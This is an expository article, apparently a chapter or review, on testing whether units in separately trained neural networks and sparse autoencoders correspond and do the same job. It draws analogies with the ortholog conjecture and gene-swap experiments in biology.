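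In practice, most forks are separate fine-tunes of one pretrained language model. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were far more stable than untrained ones, but more pretraining did not always help. When they fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, from three stages of its pretraining, the copies that started from the final checkpoint had the highest barriers on two of the tasks. Longer pretraining could also make OLMo less stable. It is therefore worth checking that neurons with the same number in two fine-tunes are active on the same inputs.

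### Networks that solve one task with different parts

Even a unit that is essential to one network may be absent from another that started from different random weights. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) provides the clearest evidence, from small networks trained on group arithmetic. A group is a set of operations that can follow one another, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two operations and has to predict the single operation that has the same effect as performing one after the other.

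A simpler example is adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. One way to do this is to turn each number into a rotation. The number $a$ becomes a turn of $2\pi ka/113$, where $k$ is a whole number from 1 to 56 that stays fixed throughout. Performing the rotations for $a$ and $b$ one after the other gives the rotation for their sum. The network then gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$2\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

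The correct answer always scores 2. An answer that is wrong by one hour scores 1.997 with $k=1$, which is hard to tell from 2, but −0.19 with $k=30$. Adding the scores for several values of $k$ separates the correct answer from the others more clearly, but the network does not need any particular value of $k$.

Each value of $k$ corresponds to a representation, a way of assigning a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the members. Other groups have their own representations, and the same method works with them. Chughtai and colleagues found that all their networks used this method, across seven groups and two architectures. Later researchers have proposed other accounts of how such networks combine the two inputs, so this description may not be final.

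Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on the rearrangements of five objects and found that which representations a network learned depended partly on its seed. The rearrangements have six representations that a network could usefully learn. Two of these turned up most often, three less often, and one never. Most networks learned two representations, but some learned more. The transformers consistently learned fewer than the simpler networks, despite having more parameters.

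In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, 119 of the 128 hidden neurons worked on one four-dimensional representation, seven worked on another, and two were never active. Removing the four-dimensional representation from the hidden layer raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. If another run learned a five-dimensional representation instead, those 119 neurons would have no counterparts in it, even though they are essential to the first network and both networks perform the same task by the same general method.

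Chughtai and colleagues call the finding evidence for "weak universality", meaning that networks share general principles but implement them with somewhat arbitrary parts. It is unclear how far this applies to large language models. Group arithmetic can be solved completely in several interchangeable ways, whereas a model that predicts text may have to learn, for example, which words are German.

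Some evidence suggests that separately trained language models share a broad organisation. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared four seeds of a 3-million-parameter language model. They measured how each of its 16 attention heads affected the prediction of individual tokens, then mapped the tokens so that those with similar patterns were close together. Numbers, word endings and repeated phrases occupied similar regions of the map in all four models. But the comparison was mostly visual, and models can have similar maps without their heads matching one to one.

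So when a unit has no counterpart, a researcher should check whether the other model does the same job with other units. In the arithmetic networks, it would be better to match the whole set of neurons that computes the answer, whichever representation they use.

### How much an SAE's features depend on its seed

Changing only an SAE's seed can have a large effect, even when the language model is the same. Paulo and Belrose found that their SAEs on Llama 3 8B had only 30% of their 131,000 features in common, though their test was fairly strict. They found the best one-to-one matching of the decoder vectors, then did the same for the encoder vectors, which determine when each feature is active. A feature counted as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

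By this test, two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more. On average, about 35% of the features in one SAE had no match in any of the other eight. The trend as the number of SAEs increased suggested that some features would remain unmatched however many they trained.

Many of the unmatched features were not obviously noise. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description predicted where the feature was active with 86.5% accuracy. However, its cosine similarity to the feature assigned to it in the other SAE was only 0.10. A feature that is easy to interpret therefore may not appear in another SAE.

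SAEs trained from different seeds shared a smaller fraction of their features when they were larger or used more features at a time, and a larger fraction when they were trained for longer. ReLU SAEs, an older type that uses an L1 penalty, agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features for each token.

Using the same seed for every SAE can create agreement that has little to do with the models. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. They suspect this helped an earlier study match features between adjacent layers of Gemma 2. The shared seed also makes it more plausible that shared initial weights explain why McCann's unrotated decoder vectors matched so well. Researchers should give each SAE its own seed, both within and between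 models.

### Stable and unstable features

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often individual features reappear. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a feature with a similar decoder vector, meaning that the cosine similarity between the two vectors was at least 0.7.

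Features reappeared about 75% of the time on average, but few were close to that figure. About 52% were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). There is no single rate of agreement for SAEs in general. These figures look much better than Paulo and Belrose's, but they come from smaller SAEs that read from a different part of a different model, and features had to match only on their decoder vectors.

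Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features from the SAE's reconstruction did far more damage to explained variance and the model's next-token prediction than removing unstable ones, which barely affected either. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones because unstable features are active less often. The unstable features also tended to respond to the surface of the text. Automatically written explanations mentioned substrings for 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of stable features, which more often responded to phrases or broader categories of meaning.

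More training helped only up to a point. The share of unstable features levelled off at around 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. Changing the type of SAE made a bigger difference:

| SAE type | Average features active per token | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
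| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The ReLU SAE was the most reproducible, but it needed almost three times as many active features as the smaller TopK setting to reconstruct the activations about equally well.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable features disappeared, as expected if stability reflects something the model has learned. But automatic explanations of the random network's features could score highly. Testing whether a feature reappears can therefore reveal a problem that researchers would miss if they relied on a plausible explanation.

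### Two descriptions of one plane

A feature can fail to reappear even when two SAEs have captured the same information. Suppose some of a model's activations lie in a plane. One SAE describes them with the decoder vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and another uses $(0.71,0.71)$ and $(0.71,-0.71)$. For the point $(3,1)$, the first SAE's features have strengths of 3 and 1, and the second's have strengths of 2.83 and 1.41:

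$$3\,(1,0)+1\,(0,1) \;=\; (3,1) \;\approx\; 2.83\,(0.71,0.71)+1.41\,(0.71,-0.71)$$

Both SAEs reconstruct the point, and both need two active features to do so. Training a TopK SAE would not favor either pair, so which pair it learns may depend on its initial weights. This is called basis ambiguity, because the two pairs of vectors are different bases for the same plane.

The ambiguity would disappear if most of the points lay along $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$. The first SAE could then represent each of those points with one feature, while the second would still need two. An L1 penalty can also resolve the ambiguity, because it depends on the total strength of the features. For $(3,1)$, the total is 4 in the first SAE and 4.24 in the second. This may partly explain why ReLU SAEs are more consistent across seeds.

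In this example, each vector has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with its best match, just above the usual threshold of 0.7. With more dimensions, the matches can be much worse. Two sets of four perpendicular vectors can span the same four-dimensional space even though no vector in one set has a similarity above 0.5 with any vector in the other. Every feature would fail the test, and a researcher who looked only at individual features would conclude that the SAEs had nothing in common.

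Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data. They built activations from 100 known features in a space of 32 dimensions, and placed 20 of those features in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. The features they learned for the plane reappeared across seeds only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was partly recoverable.

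GPT-2's unstable features showed a similar pattern. The directions that best summarised them in one SAE also approximated the unstable features in the others well. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable decoder vectors in one SAE worked nearly as well on another. However, the unstable features effectively spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, so this is a much looser match than two SAEs finding the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that basis ambiguity explains every unstable feature.

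### Measuring the baseline before comparing models

Before interpreting a mismatch between two models, a researcher should therefore measure how much SAEs trained on the same model differ. Suppose two SAEs trained on model A with different seeds share 60% of their features, and an SAE on model A shares 45% with one on model B. Of the 55% that are unmatched between the models, 40 percentage points would have gone unmatched even if the models had been identical, so only the remaining 15 need another explanation. Without the same-model baseline, it would seem that more than half of A's features are missing from B. The researcher should also measure a baseline for model B, because its SAEs may be less consistent than A's.

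The baseline is more useful for individual features. Let $p$ be the probability that a feature of model A reappears in a new SAE on model A. If B were identical to A, the probability that none of $n$ separately trained SAEs on B would contain the feature is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A single SAE has a 5% chance of missing a feature with $p=0.95$, so the feature's absence is reasonably good evidence of a difference between the models. For a feature with $p=0.3$, the chance is 70%, so its absence is weak evidence. Even with five SAEs on model B, there is a 17% chance that all of them would miss it.

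Both comparisons have to use the same measure of similarity. Correlating activations is safer than comparing decoder vectors, because imperfect alignment of the residual streams would exaggerate the difference between the models. The comparison of Pythia with Mamba used correlations and included baselines for both the SAE's seed and the network's seed. These baselines showed that architecture accounted for only a small part of the mismatch.

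Researchers should also check that each training run went normally. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared how different kinds of text influenced Pythia models with different seeds. The results were broadly consistent, except for one 410-million-parameter run whose training had gone badly wrong. If that run were model B, the mismatches would reflect the failure more than ordinary variation between seeds.

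Unstable features are better compared as groups. Once the residual streams are aligned, the researcher can find the space spanned by a group of features in A and ask how much of each decoder vector in B lies inside it. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span A's group, and $v$ is a decoder vector of length 1 from B, the share inside is

$$\lVert Q^{\mathsf T}v\rVert^2$$

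In the example of the plane, this share is 1 for both of the second SAE's vectors, even though neither appears in the first SAE. The strength of the evidence from a given share depends on the size of the group, because a random vector has an expected share of $r/d$ inside a space of $r$ dimensions out of $d$. For a plane in a residual stream with 512 coordinates, this is only 0.4%, so a share of 60% would be strong evidence of a match. If the group spans 300 dimensions, the expected share is about 59%, so a share of 60% would be almost no evidence of a match.

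## Testing whether matched units do the same job

Two units can be active on the same text, have similar connections and match far better than chance, yet do different jobs in their respective models. Biologists have the same problem with genes, and since 2011 they have argued about how far orthologs share a function.

### The ortholog conjecture

Biologists who learn what a gene does in mice usually assume that its human ortholog does the same. This assumption is based on the ortholog conjecture, the hypothesis that orthologs are more similar in function than paralogs whose sequences have diverged by the same amount.

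Nehrt, Clark and colleagues (2011) ran the first large-scale test in *Testing the Ortholog Conjecture with Comparative Functional Genomic Data from Mammals*, using more than 8,900 human and mouse genes with experimentally known functions. They looked up the genes in the Gene Ontology, a database that describes functions in a standard vocabulary, and measured how many terms each pair of related genes shared.

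Nehrt and colleagues found that paralogs were often a better guide to function than orthologs. Orthologs had an average similarity of 0.4 to 0.5 in the biological processes they take part in, whether their proteins were 51% or 99% identical. Among pairs at least 70% identical, paralogs scored higher. The human gene *MAP4K2* shares 94% of its sequence with its mouse ortholog, but their functional similarity was only 5%. Its average functional similarity to its out-paralogs was 69%. They concluded that the cell in which a protein works matters more to its function than its sequence does.

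Critics replied that the terms a gene has in the database depend partly on who studied it. *Resolving the Ortholog Conjecture* (Altenhoff, Studer and colleagues, 2012) found that paralogs within a species had terms from the same article about 40 times as often as orthologs did. Scientists who study two genes together tend to run similar experiments and describe them in similar words. Altenhoff and colleagues therefore compared only terms from articles with no author in common, and corrected for how similar two random genes appear. After these changes, orthologs were slightly more alike than paralogs across 395,328 pairs from 13 genomes. In a separate comparison of two yeasts, the corrected similarity was 0.36 for one-to-one orthologs and 0.20 for other homologs.

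Chen and Zhang (2012), in *The Ortholog Conjecture Is Untestable by the Current Gene Ontology*, examined 31 pairs of human and mouse orthologs that code for identical proteins and had been studied in the same papers. Eight pairs shared none of the Gene Ontology terms assigned from those papers. For one pair, researchers had tested the human protein's function but the mouse protein's location in the cell. Chen and Zhang instead compared gene activity in eight mammals and the chicken, and found it more similar between orthologs than between paralogs within a species.

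Later tests have mostly supported the conjecture. *Tissue-Specificity of Gene Expression Diverges Slowly between Orthologs, and Rapidly between Paralogs* measured how far each gene's activity is limited to particular tissues. Between tetrapod species, the correlation was at least 0.66 for orthologs and much lower for paralogs. Another study found no support for the conjecture after correcting for the fact that genes from the same family tree are not independent observations. But *Special Care Is Needed in Applying Phylogenetic Comparative Methods to Gene Trees* found problems in how that study had dated the duplications.

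Gabaldón and Koonin conclude that the conjecture holds as a statistical trend, although the average functional similarity between orthologs is rather weak. Langschied, Iruegas and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-level Perspective on the Evolution of Orthologs and Their Functions*, recommend treating shared function as a hypothesis to test for each pair of orthologs. They also distinguish a protein's biochemical activity from the process it serves, because a protein can keep its activity while acquiring new partners and a new role.

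Shared ancestry does not establish that two genes, or two neurons in fine-tunes of one model, do the same job. Researchers comparing two units should also study both in the same way. Describing network A's units with one language model and network B's with another could create false differences, much as separate research communities did for human and mouse genes.

### Swapping genes between species

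Biologists can test function more directly by replacing a gene with its ortholog. *Humanization of yeast genes with multiple human orthologs reveals functional divergence* reports this test for essential yeast genes, without which the cell dies, and their human orthologs. If the yeast survives the replacement, the human gene can do the yeast gene's job.

In earlier experiments by the same group, 47% of human genes with a one-to-one yeast ortholog could replace it. The new experiments covered 130 yeast genes that each have several human co-orthologs. At least one human co-ortholog could replace the yeast gene in 52 cases, but only 74 of the 308 human genes worked overall. For instance, the human gene *PSMA7* can replace the yeast gene *PRE6*, but its close relative *PSMA8* cannot. Both are orthologs of *PRE6*, so ancestry alone would not identify the working copy. Similarity scores from neural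 networks trained on protein sequences are also much weaker at this task, according to *Evaluating Pretrained Protein Language Model Embeddings as Proxies for Functional Similarity*.

These experiments had two controls. Some yeast received the delivery vehicle without a human gene, which showed what happens when nothing replaces the lost gene. Putting the yeast's own gene back rescued 41 of 42 strains, so the delivery method rarely caused a failure. A failed swap is still ambiguous because, as *Humanized yeast to model human biology, disease and evolution* points out, two genes may have similar functions but no longer be interchangeable because their species have diverged so far.

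There are four main kinds of evidence that matched units do the same job. From weakest to strongest, they are similar descriptions, similar activations on new inputs, similar effects when the units are removed, and successful substitution of one unit for the other.

### Similar descriptions

Researchers often have a language model read the passages on which a feature is most active and write a short explanation of the feature. To score the explanation, a language model uses it to judge which marked tokens actually activated the feature. Features in models A and B may differ even if both receive the description "legal contracts".

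Such descriptions can score well even when the network has learned nothing, as they did for Gerasimov and colleagues' random GPT-2. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell to around chance in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. In the smallest models, the trained version scored higher than the random one.

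The random models' features tended to respond to one or a few tokens. This makes sense because a random network still receives the same vector each time the token "contract" appears. "Active on the word 'contract'" can therefore accurately describe a feature that reflects no learning.

Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy in bits is

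$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if features become more abstract, but not in later layers of the random models.

Two transformers with random weights that split text into the same tokens could each have a feature for "contract". The two features would have similar descriptions and might also have similar activations. Dravid and colleagues found few matching neurons between untrained networks, but SAE features might behave differently. A researcher should therefore randomise the weights of A and B separately, train SAEs on the randomised models and repeat the entire matching procedure. If the original matches are no better than those between the randomised models, they are not evidence that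 A and B learned the same thing.

This control doesn't work for tests that measure the loss. A random transformer predicts text so badly that changing its activations hardly affects the loss, so those tests need other baselines.

### Similar activations on new inputs

Two units that detect different properties can correlate highly if those properties usually occur together. Contracts are full of capitalised terms such as "the Licensee", so a unit for contracts in A could correlate well with a unit for capitalised terms in B. More text of the same kind would not reveal the difference, so the researcher needs inputs that separate the two properties, such as contracts in lower case and board-game rules with capitalised terms.

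Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, gave a Gemma model all 100 sums from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9 and recorded each feature's activation at the equals sign. On a ten-by-ten grid of these sums, a feature for "the first number is 5" fills one row, whereas a feature for "the total is 5" would fill a short diagonal. The two patterns overlap only at 5 + 0, but a vague description such as "arithmetic" would fit both features.

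Units with identical activations can still feed different computations. A unit that activates on contracts in network A might make words such as "hereinafter" more likely, while its match in network B makes slang less likely.

### Similar effects when removed

To find out what a unit contributes, researchers set its activation to zero or to its average and run the model again. They can then compare how the predictions change in each model.

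To compare two matched units, it is better to remove each one, record the change in loss for each token, and check whether the two lists correlate. Comparing only the total change can be misleading. Removing either unit might raise the average loss by 0.02, in one model because it gets legal vocabulary wrong and in the other because it gets punctuation wrong. The direction of the change also matters, and McCann's steering experiments did not measure it.

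Removing a unit can also fail to reveal its role if another unit takes over. Two units with such backups would both seem to do nothing, and a careless researcher would count this as agreement. Removing the likely backups at the same time may reveal the effect.

### Successful substitution

If unit $a$ in model A matches unit $b$ in model B, a stricter test is to run both models on the same text and replace $a$'s contribution to A with $b$'s. Using $b$'s activation with $a$'s decoder vector tests only whether $b$ is active at the right times and strengths. Using $b$'s own decoder vector, after aligning the two models, also tests whether $b$ has the right effect.

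A simple score is the share of the damage that the substitute repairs:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{substituted}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

If removing $a$ raises the loss on contracts from 2.50 to 2.60 and substituting $b$ brings it down to 2.52, the recovery is 0.8. This is strong evidence of a match only if other units score lower. If a unit for legislation scores 0.7, the test barely distinguishes contracts from other legal text. As in the yeast experiments, the researcher should also put $a$ itself back by the same method, which ought to give a recovery of 1.

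#### A test that barely separates good matches from bad

Cao and colleagues carried out a substitution test on SAE features from different layers of the same model. Their matching method uses optimal transport, as Suvorikova and colleagues' does, but compares the contexts in which two features are active:

1. For each feature, find the tokens on which it is most active and weight them by the strength of the activation.
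2. Look up the model's activations on those tokens in one chosen layer, so that both features become weighted sets of points in the same space.
3. Calculate the smallest total cost of moving one set of points onto the other, and match each feature to the one with the lowest cost.

For layers 12 and 13 of Gemma-2-2B, a language model judged 58.6% of the resulting pairs to be similar, against 20.4% for an older method that compares the directions of decoder vectors. In GPT-2, where Cao and colleagues matched layers 5 and 6, the advantage was much smaller, at 68.2% against 66.2%.

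Cao and colleagues then rebuilt one layer's activations from the other layer's matched features. In Gemma, the loss was 2.74784 with their matches and 2.74774 with the older method's. Their pairs had seemed similar almost three times as often, but they were no better as substitutes. Cao and colleagues take the competitive loss as evidence that their method finds features with the same role, but the test hardly separates good matches from bad ones, perhaps because the replaced activations have little effect on the average loss. Substituting random features would show how far the loss can rise, and measuring the loss only where a feature is active would make the test more sensitive.

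To extend the method to separately trained models, a researcher could find the tokens on which B's feature is most active, run the same text through A, and use A's activations for both features. This would avoid aligning the residual streams, but it would hide distinctions that only B makes. If A represents German and Dutch almost identically, B's separate features for them would look alike.

### Model stitching and feature transfer

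Researchers can also test many features at once with model stitching, which joins the early layers of model A to the later layers of model B through a learned map. Godfrey and colleagues did much the same with image networks. If the later layers of B still predict well, the map has carried over much of the information they require.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this with pairs of language models from the same family. They used affine maps, which multiply the activations by a matrix and add a constant vector:

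$$h_B \approx h_A P + b$$

They trained one map in each direction to reproduce the other model's activations, with a penalty if going there and back changed the original. The losses on ordinary web text were:

| Smaller and larger model | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Start in smaller, finish in larger | Start in larger, finish in smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
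| GPT2-small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues say the stitched models perform close to the originals. That is fair for GPT-2, where joining the start of the small model to the end of the larger one worked about as well as the small model alone. For Gemma, stitching in the same direction gave a loss 0.92 higher than the larger model's, or about 2.5 times its perplexity.

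The maps can also transfer individual directions between models. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on Pythia-70M's activations, then applied them to Pythia-160M's activations mapped into the smaller model's space. The classifiers were about as accurate as ones trained directly on the larger model. With the Gemma models, the researchers transferred steering vectors that make a model answer in another language. These vectors worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others, with better results for more common languages.

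Whole SAEs transferred less well. They did better than random SAEs but clearly worse than SAEs trained on the larger model. Still, using them as a starting point reduced the computation needed to reach a high explained variance by 30% to 50%. Features for sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while features for meaning tended to transfer either very well or badly.

Testing only a feature's expected role may not be enough to show that it does the same job in two models. Attention heads often attend to the marker at the start of the text, which in effect switches them off. Chen and colleagues found a feature in GPT2-small that encouraged this in a later head, and confirmed it by removing the feature's contribution to that head. After transfer to GPT2-medium, the feature still helped to switch off a head, but it also did the opposite, switching attention on.

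#### How a flexible map can create a match

A successful stitch is weaker evidence about the original models when the map is more flexible. In the extreme case, the map could be a large neural network that reconstructs the input text from A's activations, runs its own copy of B on that text and outputs B's activations. The stitched model would then work perfectly even if A had no units like B's.

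An affine map is much more limited, but it can still combine units. If A has separate units for German and Dutch, the map can add them to imitate a unit in B for both languages, even though A has no such unit. The map can also amplify signals, which a rotation can't do. For example, a direction that barely varies in A might happen to correlate with contracts, and the map could multiply it by 100 to produce a strong signal in B.

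Small samples make the problem worse. A map from a model with 512 coordinates has 513 adjustable numbers for each coordinate of B, so it can fit almost any values on 513 tokens, including random ones. Researchers should therefore fit the map on one set of text and test it on another. They can also fit the same kind of map from a randomised copy of A. If that map works just as well for a given feature, the match doesn't depend on anything A learned.

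A transferred SAE maps B's activations into A's coordinates and then applies A's original encoder. If the map is good, each transferred feature will be active on much the same inputs as the original, even if B has no unit of its own for the property that feature represents. To find out whether B has one, a researcher has to train a separate SAE on B and look for the feature there.

### Comparing whole mechanisms

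Two networks may solve a task in the same way even if their individual units don't match. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a way to test for this without describing how they do so. It defines two interpretations, or accounts of how a model solves a task, as equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other.

Their algorithm, Congruity, makes variants of each model by changing components that don't matter for the task. It then checks whether the internal activations of one variant are closer to those of another variant of the same model or to those of a variant of the other model. If both models use the same method, each outcome should be about equally likely. Let $p$ be the share of comparisons in which the variant of the same model is closer. The score is

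$$1 - |2p - 1|$$

A $p$ of 0.5 gives a score of 1, a $p$ of 0.9 gives 0.2, and a $p$ of 1 gives 0.

Sun and Toneva tested the score on transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 transformers for each. Models with the same algorithm scored high. The average was 0.43 within the group of sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflects partial similarity.

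They also used a task in which a language model completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier research had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different mechanisms to produce "Mary". Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two Pythia models resembled particular GPT-2 models more than expected.

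Congruity compares mechanisms for a whole task, so a high score does not identify matching units. It also requires researchers to know which components matter for the task. It compares activations by how well a linear map converts one set into the other, so its score might not show that Chughtai and colleagues' arithmetic networks use the same method with different representations.

### What a claim of sameness should state

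Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes several ways in which parts of different models can be "the same". They can have the same function, appear at the same point in training, sit in similar positions, interact similarly with other parts, or occupy similar regions of weight space. Parts that match in one of these ways may not match in another. Trott studied attention heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models of four sizes, with nine seeds per size. The heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps in all the models, but their positions varied much more than the timing did.

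A claim that two units are the same should therefore state five things. The example is an invented report on contract units in two separately trained models.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Whether the units share an ancestor, and what separated them | Separate initial weights, so the units are convergent counterparts |
| Alignment | The type of map and the text used to fit it | A rotation fitted on 10 million tokens and tested on other text |
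| Similarity | The measure, the inputs and the rule for choosing pairs | Reciprocal best match, with a correlation of 0.82 on new contracts |
| Baseline | The result of the same procedure where the answer is known | 0.88 after retraining A's SAE, 0.15 between randomised models, and 0.40 for the next-best unit in B |
| Causal test | The intervention, the inputs and the controls | B's unit recovers 80% of the loss from removing A's, the next-best unit recovers 25%, and A's own unit recovers 100% |

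Without the causal test, we could conclude that the two units respond to the same text, but not that they do the same job.
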